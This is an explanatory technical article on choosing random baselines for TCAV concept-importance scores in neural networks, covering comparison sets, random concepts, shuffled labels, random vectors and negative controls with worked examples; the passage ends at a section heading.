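# Random-concept baselines: how to choose the comparison when testing whether a concept matters to a neural network

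## What does a concept importance score measure, and why does it need a random comparison?

A neural network that classifies images has a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations, which the next layer takes in. The last layer computes one number for each class, called the class logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A single earlier layer can have tens of thousands of activations, and nobody decided in advance what any of them should represent.

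Concept-based interpretability is the attempt to relate those activations to ideas that people have words for, such as stripes, redness or a symptom of a disease. An older approach, the saliency map, marks the pixels that most affect a prediction. It can show that an animal's flank mattered, but not whether the flank's pattern or its colour was responsible. In a concept method, the analyst starts with an idea, gathers examples of it, and measures how the network's output responds.

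The best-known method of this family is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). Their running example is how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. TCAV produces a number between 0 and 1 for one concept, one class and one layer. It is still the usual starting point. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) call it a foundational framework for later concept methods and apply it to tables and text as well as images. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023) applies the same steps to recordings of brain activity.

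The procedure gives a score for any set of examples, even if the examples have nothing in common.

### How TCAV arrives at a score

The analyst first collects a concept set, the examples that define the concept. For "striped" these might be photographs of striped cloth, striped fish and striped walls. The network needs no class for the concept, and the pictures need not come from its training data; for some of their concepts Kim and colleagues used just 30 pictures from an image search engine. Alongside it goes a comparison set, usually of random images, against which the concept has to stand out. (Other authors speak of negative examples or counterexamples.)

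The analyst then picks a layer $l$ and splits the network there. The first part, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ into the activations at layer $l$, and the second part, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the logit of class $k$. Running both sets through $f_l$ makes each example a point in a space with one dimension per activation in the layer.

Next comes a linear classifier, which looks for a flat boundary with the concept points on one side and the comparison points on the other. The vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the concept side, is the concept activation vector or CAV, written $v_C^l$ for a concept $C$. It is the direction in which activations become more like those of the concept set and less like those of the comparison set. Analysts have several ways to fit it. The original software defaults to a support vector machine, which seeks the boundary with the widest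 gap, and logistic regression is also common. The simplest recipe, which Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, list among the standard ones, subtracts one average from the other:

$$v_C^l = \hat\mu_{\text{concept}} - \hat\mu_{\text{comparison}}$$

where each $\hat\mu$ is the mean activation vector of a set. Wenkmann and Garreau find that the different recipes give very similar vectors, so the difference of means is a fair one to think with.

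So far the class has played no part. It enters with the sensitivity, the rate at which the class logit changes when the activations of one input move a little way along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the direction in activation space in which the logit rises fastest, starting from the input's activations. As Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, its dot product with the CAV is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is greater. For a zebra photograph, a positive sensitivity to "striped" means that a small push towards stripes in the activations at layer $l$ would raise the zebra logit. The formula does not measure whether the photograph already shows stripes. A higher zebra logit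 also doesn't guarantee a different answer, since the same push may raise other logits too.

Finally the analyst computes the sensitivity for every input in $X_k$, a collection of inputs of class $k$, and takes the share with a positive value:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n^+}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in $X_k$ and $n^+$ is the number of those inputs whose sensitivity is greater than zero.

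This share is the TCAV score. If "striped" scores 0.8 for zebras, a small step along the CAV would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra pictures. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision.

### What scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 mean

Because the score counts signs, its neutral value is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the concept direction raises the logit for almost every input of the class, and a score near 0 means that it lowers the logit for almost all of them. A score near 0.5 means that it raises the logit for about half the inputs and lowers it for the rest, so it has no consistent influence.

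A score near 0 means that the concept counts against the class, not that it is unimportant. A concept that carries no information about the class should give a score that does not differ significantly from the scores of random CAVs. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction correctly for a network trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. One of its classes is "striped triangles". A square is evidence against a triangle, and a network that has learned this should give "square" a score near 0 for that class because the concept matters. Kim and colleagues miss the distinction when they discuss a network that grades diabetic eye disease. They present a low score as the fitting result for a concept with no diagnostic relevance, although their own formula gives low scores to concepts that count against the class.

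Schnoor and colleagues note one exception. The formula counts only sensitivities strictly above zero, so it treats a sensitivity of exactly zero the same as a negative one. If the class logit did not depend on the layer's activations, every gradient would be zero and every concept would score 0. An analyst who finds a score of 0 should therefore check the sensitivities before concluding that the concept counts against the class. Schnoor and colleagues' own variant of the score assigns the neutral value of one half to an input whose gradient is zero.

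The score also doesn't depend on the size of the sensitivities. Suppose four zebra pictures have sensitivities of 5, 4, 6 and −1 to one concept, and 0.005, 0.004, 0.006 and −0.001 to another. Both concepts score 0.75. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore slightly overstate the case when they write that a low score indicates a *strong* negative effect. It indicates a widespread one, which may be tiny. Similarly, a score of 0.5 can come from sensitivities that hover around zero, or from large and opposite effects on two halves of the class. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take magnitude into account, and *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, describes aggregation by sign and by magnitude as alternatives. The share of positive signs remains the standard score.

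Within these limits, the score can reflect what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues built a test with three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), in which each training picture had a caption written into it. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption was wrong, and then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether each network had relied on the image or the text. For cabs, accuracy stayed high without captions, and the image concept's score was high too. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the image concept's score rose with it. This is decent evidence that TCAV can rank two concepts when the experimenters have planted both and at least one of them is strong. An analyst testing candidate concepts on an unfamiliar network is in a worse position, because the network may not use some of them.

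### An example in two dimensions

In a small example, a layer has two activations and a class has five inputs. The concept set has a mean activation of (3, 1) and the comparison set has a mean of (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), and rescaling it to length 1 gives the CAV (1, 0). A second analyst takes two sets of arbitrary images and treats one as the concept set. That set is a random concept, and the direction learned from it is a random CAV. The two sets have means of (1.1, 0.9) and (1.0, 1.1), which are close but not identical because the samples are finite. Their difference is (0.1, −0.2).

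| Gradient of the class logit | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Sensitivity along (0.1, −0.2) | Sensitivity along (0.1, −0.2) rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.34 |
| (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | −0.35 | −1.57 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The concept scores 0.8 and the random concept scores 0.6. An analyst who saw only the 0.6 might report that the random concept has a mild positive influence on the class.

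The analyst could have seen from the raw vectors how small the accidental difference was, since its length is about 0.22 and the real difference has length 2. Sensitivities along the raw vectors have an average size of 2.4 for the concept and 0.22 for the accident, an elevenfold gap. But Kim and colleagues define sensitivity with a CAV of unit length, and rescaling removes nearly all of this gap, changing the averages to 1.2 and 0.98. An analyst who checks the sensitivities as well as the score would therefore find values of similar size in both columns. The score is unaffected by the length of the vector because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, which don't change when the vector is multiplied by a positive number. Fitting a support vector machine instead of using the difference of means does not help, because when a boundary separates two sets cleanly, the weight vector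 gets longer as the gap between the sets gets narrower.

The choice of which arbitrary set to treat as the concept was also arbitrary. If the analyst had swapped the two sets, the direction would have been (−0.1, 0.2) and the score 0.4. Swapping the sets reverses any random CAV, and the two scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. So when both sets are drawn from the same source in the same way, random concepts score 0.5 on average. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) also gives 0.5 as the expected score for random image patches.

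Random concepts can score far from 0.5 even though their average is 0.5. In this example, about a third of all possible directions score 0.8, another third score 0.2, and the rest are split equally between 0.6 and 0.4. None can score 0.5, because with five inputs the score is always a multiple of 0.2. Four of the five gradients point roughly to the right, so any direction that also points to the right gets a positive sign for most inputs in the class. A direction picked at random would therefore match the concept's score of 0.8 about one time in three. That score may still reflect a real influence of the concept, but it is not enough to establish one. To learn how unusual 0.8 is, the analyst has to score arbitrary directions in the same layer for the same class.

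### Why a direction is always there to find

Real layers have far more than two dimensions, which makes accidental directions easier to find. If a layer has more activations than the two sets have examples in total, a flat boundary can almost always separate the sets without error, whatever the examples are. For example, in a layer with thousands of activations, such a boundary can almost always separate fifty random photographs from fifty others. Kim and colleagues warned from the beginning that a randomly chosen set of images "will still produce a CAV".

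Testing the classifier on held-out examples catches part of the problem, because a boundary between two arbitrary sets should do no better than chance on them. But an analyst who skips this test will still get a score, and it may not look odd. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and learned CAVs for the features that doctors look for in a lesion. With random images as the comparison set, the classifiers for these concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Other comparison images raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%, and the TCAV scores from the two groups of CAVs were not qualitatively different. Even good accuracy shows only that the network's activations differ between the two sets, not that the class logit depends on that difference.

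The score also varies by chance with the choice of comparison examples. Each run draws a comparison set and uses it to learn a CAV, and Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same concept may score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. A score of 0.7 suggests that the concept favours the class, while 0.5 suggests that it has no consistent effect.

The remedy is to run random concepts through the whole procedure, with the same layer and class inputs, and check whether the real concept's scores differ from theirs. For instance, Nicolson and colleagues use the mean score of a set of random CAVs as each layer's neutral value, instead of assuming it is 0.5.

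An example from the original paper shows how an untested score can mislead. Kim and colleagues scored three textures (striped, zigzagged and dotted) for the class "zebra" in the image classifier GoogLeNet, using relative CAVs, for which the other textures serve as the comparison set. In the layer mixed4a, "dotted" scored high, which suggested that the network treated dots as a sign of a zebra. But when they relearned the CAVs many times and applied a t-test to the scores, the CAVs of that layer failed. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. Li describes a similar result for the layer mixed4c, where "striped" and "zigzagged" passed a comparison with scores from random CAVs and "dotted" did not. Anyone who knows what a zebra looks like would have doubted the high score for dots without a test. But an analyst studying a skin lesion or a retina may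 be running TCAV to learn whether a feature matters, and so can't rely on common sense to spot a misleading score.

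## What can "random" mean, and what does each version test?

In a TCAV analysis, "random" can refer to the images that a classifier learns to separate from the concept images, an arbitrary set of images used in place of the concept images, shuffled labels, or a vector of random numbers. Some papers also use a coherent concept that should be irrelevant to the class as a comparison. Each comparison has a different null hypothesis (the assumption the analyst tries to reject), so a concept can pass one test and fail another.

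| What the analyst varies or adds | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New comparison sets for the same concept set | The concept's average score is 0.5 | The score does not hinge on one comparison set, though an arbitrary set can pass too |
| Random concepts | The concept set is one more arbitrary set | The concept's direction affects the class more consistently than the directions of arbitrary sets |
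| Shuffled labels | It makes no difference which of the pooled examples carry the concept label | The true split matters more than arbitrary splits of the same examples |
| Random vectors | The concept's direction is like one chosen without any data | The direction is special within the layer, though a random concept's direction may be too |
| A negative control | The procedure finds no link where none exists | The procedure gives false alarms, or the control does have a link to the class |

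### The comparison set is part of the measurement

Every CAV needs a comparison set, so even the CAV of a real concept depends partly on random data. Wenkmann and Garreau draw the comparison examples uniformly from the network's training set. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, also allow pure noise, which they use as the comparison for the concept "blue" in an image classifier.

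A CAV points from the comparison set towards the concept set, so it depends on both equally. In Nicolson and colleagues' network for coloured shapes, the direction for red pointed partly away from the directions for blue and green, because an object could have only one colour. The "red" CAV therefore also meant "not blue" and "not green". Schnoor and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers have largely overlooked this dependence on a rather arbitrary choice. They demonstrate an attack that deliberately alters a CAV to shift the sensitivities of chosen classes towards a chosen sign. An analyst who draws ordinary photographs is unlikely to produce this worst case by accident.

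Redrawing the comparison set shows how much a score depends on it. Kim and colleagues keep the concept set fixed, learn its CAV against many comparison sets (typically 500) and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. An arbitrary concept set can pass this test, so passing doesn't rule out chance. Suppose an analyst picks 50 photographs at random, calls them a concept, and keeps them while drawing 50 new comparison photographs for every run. The mean activation of the 50 fixed photographs differs a little from the mean of all photographs, as it does for any finite sample. The same accidental difference enters every run, so it can shift the mean score away from 0.5.

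If all inputs of the class have the same gradient, a run scores 1 when the fixed set's mean lies further along the gradient than the comparison set's mean, and 0 when it doesn't. Over many runs, the average score approaches the share of possible comparison sets whose mean lies less far along the gradient than the fixed set's. Because the fixed set is drawn from the same population, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It has a 90% chance of lying outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, and further runs only make the analyst more certain of a meaningless result. Real gradients differ between inputs, which pulls the average towards 0.5 but doesn't remove the problem. The analyst has to redraw both sets for each run to obtain a null distribution.

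### Random concepts, and why they centre on 0.5

Nicolson and colleagues redraw both the concept set and the comparison set. They learn each real concept's CAV against many random sets (30 unless they state otherwise). They then pair these random sets with each other, using one set in each pair as the concept and the other as the comparison. They report that the mean score of the resulting random CAVs, which is their neutral value, is often very close to 0.5.

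If the real concept's scores differ from those of the arbitrary sets, its direction raises or lowers the class logit more consistently than their directions do. The analyst still doesn't know which property of the concept images causes the difference. For example, if every picture of stripes also has a white background, the background may be the cause.

The value of 0.5 follows from a symmetry. Swapping the two sets, as in the earlier example, reverses a random CAV and turns a score of $t$ into $1-t$ if no sensitivity is exactly zero. If the CAV comes from a fitted classifier, the fitting must also treat the two labels alike. When two equally large sets come from one population, the analyst is equally likely to draw them in either order. Scores of $t$ and $1-t$ are therefore equally likely, so the distribution of scores is symmetric about 0.5, however wide it is.

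The argument also assumes that no input has a sensitivity of exactly zero and that the two sets are the same size. If a share $z$ of the inputs has zero sensitivity, the two scores add up to $1-z$, so the mean is 0.45 when $z$ is 0.1. *FastCAV* (2025) follows Kim and colleagues in using sets of equal size. With unequal sets, such as one of 50 and one of 500, swapping them produces a different experiment, so the symmetry is only approximate. An analyst who scores every pair in both orders gets a mean of exactly 0.5 by construction (barring zeros), whatever the population, so that mean can't reveal whether something has gone wrong.

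The condition most likely to fail in practice is that both sets come from one population. Schnoor and colleagues derive the mean and covariance of a CAV that an analyst computes as a difference of means:

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

Here $\mu_C$ and $\mu_N$ are the mean activations of the populations from which the concept set and the comparison set are drawn, $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_N$ are the covariances of those populations, and $n_C$ and $n_N$ are the sizes of the two sets. If both sets come from the same population, the expected CAV is zero, so on average the random CAVs don't lean towards any direction over its opposite. When the populations differ, the expected CAV is generally not zero, and the random CAVs lean towards one side.

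Consider an analyst who wants random concepts that have nothing to do with zebras. The analyst draws them from unrelated classes only, but draws the comparison sets from all classes. Let $\pi$ be the share of all images that belong to zebras or similar animals. The expected CAV is then

$$\mu_{\text{unrelated}} - \mu_{\text{all}} = \pi\,(\mu_{\text{unrelated}} - \mu_{\text{related}})$$

which points from the related classes towards the unrelated ones. A step in that direction will usually lower the zebra logit, so these random concepts will tend to score below 0.5, even though nobody gave them a theme.

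Larger sets make the tilt worse because the covariance shrinks while the expected CAV stays the same. We can calculate the size of the tilt for the earlier example with two activations and five inputs. Suppose 5% of all images are related to the class, with a mean activation of (2.9, 1), and the unrelated images have a mean of (0.9, 1). The mean of all images is then (1, 1), and the expected CAV is (−0.1, 0). If the activations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the mean scores are as follows.

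| Images in each set | Mean score, one population for both sets | Mean score, random concepts from unrelated classes only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

An analyst who assumed that 0.5 was neutral would conclude from the last row that random concepts count strongly against the class. The baseline may still be usable if the analyst compares the real concept's score with the random concepts' actual scores, and learns both kinds of CAV against comparison sets from the same population.

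### Shuffled labels

The analyst can build a null distribution without new images by pooling the concept examples with the comparison examples, reassigning the labels at random, learning a CAV from the new split, and repeating this many times. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses this method in a variant of TCAV that takes a fixed-length step along the CAV instead of computing a derivative. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the concept's score.

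A small example uses the same five gradients, two concept examples with activations (3, 0) and (3, 2), and two comparison examples with activations (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.5). There are six ways to give two of the four examples the concept label, and these form three pairs with the labels swapped.

| Examples with the concept label | CAV (difference of means) | TCAV score | Score with the labels reversed |
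|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (3, 2), the true labels | (2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (3, 2) and (1, 1.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| (3, 2) and (1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The true labels score 0.8, as do two of the other five labellings, and the remaining three score 0.2. All six scores are equally far from 0.5, so there is no evidence that the true labels matter. With 50 examples on each side, there are about $10^{29}$ labellings, so the analyst draws a sample of them. When the two groups are the same size, every labelling has its opposite in the collection, which centres the scores on 0.5. If one group is larger, as it may be when several other concepts serve as the comparison, the collection no longer contains these opposites and the centre can move away from 0.5.

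Unlike random concepts, shuffled sets contain concept examples. If a split happens to put 30 of the 50 concept examples on one side and 20 on the other, the difference of means includes a fifth of the true difference between the groups. When the groups are equally large and $\delta$ is the difference between their means, the pool's covariance is the within-group covariance plus $\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. Shuffled CAVs therefore vary more along the concept's direction than random CAVs from outside images would.

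If the class does respond to that direction, more of the shuffled scores will lie near 0 and 1, so a strong concept widens its own null distribution. This makes the comparison conservative, which is probably the better way to err. The analyst doesn't have to decide which outside population counts as random, but the result applies only to one comparison set and may reflect that set's peculiarities.

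### Random vectors

The option that takes the least computation is to draw a vector of random numbers, without using any examples. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, propose directions drawn uniformly from the unit sphere as a reference for TCAV scores. They wanted to screen many candidate directions (500 in their simulation) for interesting ones, and with random vectors they didn't have to fit a classifier for every draw. However, they note that such vectors undersample the directions in which activations are dense.

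The covariance formula makes the drawback precise. If both sets of a random concept have size $n$ and come from a population with covariance $\Sigma$, the random CAV has mean zero and covariance $2\Sigma/n$. It varies most in the directions in which the activations themselves vary most. A vector from the unit sphere is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction. (The size $n$ only affects the length of the random CAV, which the TCAV score ignores.)

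For one input with gradient $g$, the variance of the sensitivity is $g^\top \mathrm{Cov}(v)\, g$. Schnoor and colleagues use this expression in α-TCAV to estimate how uncertain each sensitivity is. The variance equals $2g^\top\Sigma g/n$ for a random concept. For an isotropic vector, it is proportional to $g^\top g$, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the activation distribution.

This matters for the score if the inputs of a class share a gradient component in a high-variance direction. Suppose one direction in a layer, perhaps brightness, has 100 times the variance of any other. Each input's gradient has a component of 0.3 along brightness and a remainder of length 1, and the remainders of different inputs are at right angles. Along an isotropic vector, the shared component contributes $0.3^2 = 0.09$ to the variance of a sensitivity and the remainder contributes 1. The sensitivities of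 different inputs then have nearly independent signs, so most scores lie close to 0.5. Along a random CAV, the shared component contributes $0.09 \times 100 = 9$ and the remainder still contributes 1. Most sensitivities then have the same sign, so many scores lie near 0 or 1.

For a class with many inputs and normally distributed vectors, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.11 with isotropic vectors and 0.42 with random concepts. A real concept that scored 0.85 would beat more than 99.9% of the isotropic vectors, but more than a third of the random concepts would score at least as high. An analyst who compared it only with isotropic vectors would report that the concept matters, though it may differ from its comparison set only in brightness.

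Real networks respond differently to the two kinds of direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the activations in a middle layer of a small language model along several kinds of random direction. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, averaged over about 2 million tokens of web text. Isotropic directions changed the output less than directions whose covariance matched that of real activations. The matched directions had almost the same effect as directions from one real activation to another. These results support the argument about covariance, but they don't test the spread of TCAV scores, because the experiments measured the size of an effect after a finite step and TCAV counts the signs of derivatives.

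Lee and Heimersheim's conclusions depended on the baseline. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features, with small errors. Earlier researchers had called these errors pathological because they disturbed the language model's output much more than isotropic changes of the same size. The errors no longer looked pathological when compared with directions of matched covariance, although the comparison varied from layer to layer. All types of autoencoder feature in the study had more effect than isotropic directions, but only some had more effect than covariance-matched directions.

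Lee and Heimersheim also found a fault in an earlier baseline that did match the covariance. Its directions ran from the input's own activation to a random one, so they all shared a component that removed the original activation. This component made the baseline's effect larger. Drawing a random concept and its comparison set from two populations causes a similar problem, because it also leaves a systematic component in a direction meant to be random.

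A vector with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ is thus a reasonable substitute for a random concept when CAVs are differences of means. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, another way to fit a linear classifier, gives nearly the same direction when its penalty on large weights is strong. With a weak penalty, a classifier can favour directions in which the activations vary little, so its random CAVs need not have covariance $2\Sigma/n$. Fitting the same classifier to random sets avoids having to assume a covariance.

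### Negative controls

Unlike a random concept, the concept an analyst cares about has a theme. Because its examples resemble one another, their mean usually lies well away from the mean of the comparison images, and its CAV changes little from run to run. A negative control also uses a coherent concept. The analyst pairs it with a class that should be unrelated to it and runs the whole procedure, including the significance test.

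Pfau and colleagues chose the great white shark as the control class for textures and the apron for colours. They took the first class in ImageNet's label order that seemed unrelated to the concept, which leaves less room to pick a convenient one. These pairs of concept and class let them measure how often a significance test gave a false positive.

If a negative control is significant, the procedure may be too lenient, or the network may have learned an association that nobody expected. Pfau and colleagues judged by intuition that the pairs were unrelated, which could be wrong. For example, aprons in photographs may well be white more often than green, and a network could use that. A control is more convincing when the experimenter built the data and knows that the concept can't help predict the class.

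A single irrelevant concept, used as a negative control, provides only one direction. In a layer where the gradients of a class point roughly the same way, almost any fixed direction scores near 0 or near 1, so that concept may get a stable, extreme score by chance. Using many unrelated coherent concepts would give a null distribution, which could be much wider than the one from random mixtures of images. It would also correspond to a different null hypothesis, that the tested concept is no more relevant than other coherent concepts.

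### Scores with the comparison built in

Two other constructions build the comparison into the score itself. The first is the relative CAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair. For two concepts $C$ and $D$, the analyst trains the classifier on their two sets, without random images. An input's position along the resulting vector indicates whether it is closer to $C$ or to $D$. With three or more concepts, such as the textures tested for zebras, the analyst trains a classifier for each concept against the pooled examples of the others. Pfau and colleagues learn their CAVs this way with 100 to 300 examples per concept. *ConEx* (2026) does so with a difference of means and equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

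*Concept Activation Vectors for Generating User-Defined 3D Shapes*, a paper on sculpting shapes such as cars, notes that a CAV learned against a random set need not equal one learned against another concept. For a difference of means, the relation between the two is simple. If $m_C$, $m_D$ and $m_N$ are the mean activations of the two concept sets and a random comparison set, then

$$m_C - m_D = (m_C - m_N) - (m_D - m_N)$$

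A positive sensitivity to $C$ relative to $D$ therefore means that the class logit responds more favourably to $C$ than to $D$, though both responses may be negative. For example, stripes can score high relative to dots even if stripes slightly lower the zebra logit, as long as dots lower it much more. A relative CAV tests whether stripes favour the class more than the rival concepts do, so it is not a null for testing whether stripes matter. The rivals' scores are also linked, because each concept helps to define the others' directions.

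The second construction is a paired score. Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser (2026), in *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a network to predict the moments at which viewers of lecture videos pause or rewind. Their 15 concepts include a visible formula, a visible instructor and a cut between slides. For each concept they also trained a CAV for a random concept, and they counted the inputs for which the first sensitivity exceeded the second:

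$$\frac{|\{x \in X^+ : S_C(x) > S_R(x)\}|}{|X^+|}$$

$X^+$ contains the inputs for which the network predicts the behaviour, $S_C$ is the sensitivity to the concept, and $S_R$ is the sensitivity to the random concept. Cuts between slides scored close to 1 in every set of input features the network received.

Sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, so $S_C(x) > S_R(x)$ exactly when the gradient has a positive dot product with $v_C - v_R$. The paired score is therefore an ordinary TCAV score for the difference between the two CAVs. If both CAVs were raw differences of means against one shared comparison set, that set's mean would cancel out in the subtraction. The result would be the concept set's mean minus the random set's mean, which is the concept's CAV with the random set as its comparison.

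Glandorf and colleagues avoid this collapse because they fit classifiers and rescale every CAV to length 1. Rescaling gives the random CAV as much weight as the concept CAV, however small the accidental difference that produced it. In the five-input example, the concept's sensitivity is higher than the rescaled random CAV's for four inputs. For one of those four, both sensitivities are negative and the concept's is just less negative. If the random CAV had pointed the opposite way, the concept's sensitivity would have been higher for only three inputs.

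A single paired score therefore depends heavily on the random concept in it. If the network did not respond to the concept, $S_C$ would be zero everywhere, and the score would equal the share of inputs with a negative sensitivity to the random concept. That share could be 0.9 or 0.1, and it averages 0.5 only over many random concepts with a symmetric distribution. Glandorf and colleagues repeated their procedure 25 times with different training/test splits of the examples, and tested the scores against 0.5. Such a test needs a new random concept in every repeat, because reusing one would push all 25 scores in the same direction.

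## From which examples should a random concept be drawn?

A random set has to be drawn from some population, which the analyst chooses. Sets of random holiday photographs and sets of random skin lesion images have different mean activations, so they lead to different CAVs. The analyst also decides which examples to leave out, whether to crop or pad the rest so that they look like the concept examples, and how many to use. All of these decisions can change the average direction of the CAVs except set size, which affects only how widely single CAVs scatter around that average.

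### How the comparison population turns a CAV

For a CAV that is a difference of means, the effect is easy to write down. Suppose the analyst replaces one comparison population $N$ with another, $N'$. If $m_C$, $m_N$ and $m_{N'}$ are the mean activations, then

$$m_C - m_{N'} = (m_C - m_N) + (m_N - m_{N'})$$

The switch adds the last term to the CAV. This term depends only on the difference between the two comparison populations, not on the concept.

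Suppose an analyst tests the concept "racket" on a network that recognises scenes. The layer has two activations. The first is 1 for pictures with a racket and 0 for all others, and the second is 1 for outdoor pictures and 0 for indoor ones. Four in five racket pictures show an outdoor tennis court, so the concept set has a mean of (1, 0.8). The comparison pictures contain no rackets.

The class is "beach", and the gradients of its logit for five beach photographs are (0.1, 1), (−0.2, 1), (−0.4, 1), (−0.6, 1) and (−0.9, 1). Outdoor surroundings therefore raise the logit for all five, while a racket lowers it for four.

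| Comparison set | Mean activation | "Racket" CAV | TCAV score for "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outdoor scenes | (0, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Half outdoor scenes | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| Four-fifths outdoor scenes, like the racket pictures | (0, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0.2 |

With the first comparison set, the analyst would report that rackets raise the network's score for beaches. The CAV is 39 degrees away from the pure racket direction because it is partly an "outdoors" direction. Redrawing the comparison set doesn't help, since every new draw also lacks outdoor scenes. Random concepts drawn from the same pictures don't help either, because those pictures are all indoors and so the scores can't show how strongly the class responds to the difference between indoors and outdoors.

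The right comparison set depends on the purpose. The third set tests whether the racket matters apart from its surroundings. If half of the network's usual inputs are outdoor scenes, the second set tests whether typical racket pictures, tennis courts included, favour the class more than ordinary pictures do.

The added term is also the same for every concept the analyst tests against the new population, so concepts that share a comparison set can look alike. Nicolson and colleagues saw this with their melanoma network. For each medical feature, their dataset labels a lesion as regular, irregular or absent. When they used the "absent" images as the comparison set, the regular and irregular versions of a feature often had the most similar CAVs, although they are opposites. "Regular vascular structures", for instance, had a cosine similarity of zero or less with every concept except "irregular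 vascular structures", where it was 0.11. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The pattern disappeared when they used random images instead.

They suspect that the shared comparison set was responsible, which fits the formula. With random images, all concepts share one comparison population, so no pair stands out, whereas only the two versions of a feature share a population of "absent" images. Both CAVs contrast their concept with lesions that have no vascular structures, so the component they share may represent the presence of vascular structures. An analyst who wants to know whether irregularity matters would do better to contrast irregular structures with regular ones.

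Nicolson and colleagues concluded that the medical CAVs could not give meaningful TCAV scores with either comparison set.

### One network, two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, changed the whole dataset used to train the CAVs, both the concept images and the comparison images. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), two datasets in which people have labelled the objects. For each of 32 concepts, they trained a logistic regression on the network's second-to-last layer to tell images with the concept from the rest of the dataset, which served as the comparison set.

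The classifiers worked well, ranking an image with the concept above one without it an average of 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". The layer has 512 activations, and two directions drawn uniformly at random in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two "rock" CAVs were no more alike than random directions.

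This result doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison set, because the concept images changed too. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

The low similarity may also exaggerate the practical difference. Logistic regression can put weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, so two classifiers may agree about most images even when their weight vectors are far apart. Some of the gap could also be sampling noise, because Ramaswamy and colleagues did not compare vectors from two samples of the same dataset. They also did not compare TCAV scores. Their experiment is good evidence that a CAV depends on more than the network, but it does not show how often changing the dataset would reverse a conclusion about a class.

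Two other methods in the same study come closer to that question. The first predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts in an image. Its main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dogs were important for cornfields only with Pascal. The second method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with the concept that activates it most. About half of 123 neurons received very different labels from the two datasets (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). Neither method uses CAVs, but both take their examples from a labelled dataset, as CAVs do.

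Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's last layer, retrained it on the new images to reproduce the network's original predictions, and checked how often it succeeded. The success rate was 75.7% on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. For a bird-recognition network, using images from the bird dataset it was trained on, the rate was 89.3%. An analyst with several possible sources of random images could run the same check on each.

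The network's own training or test data, if available, are usually the natural source of random examples. Nicolson and colleagues define the comparison set as images sampled randomly from the network's usual distribution. If the examples come from elsewhere, every CAV will also reflect the difference between that source and the network's usual inputs.

### Leaving out the concept

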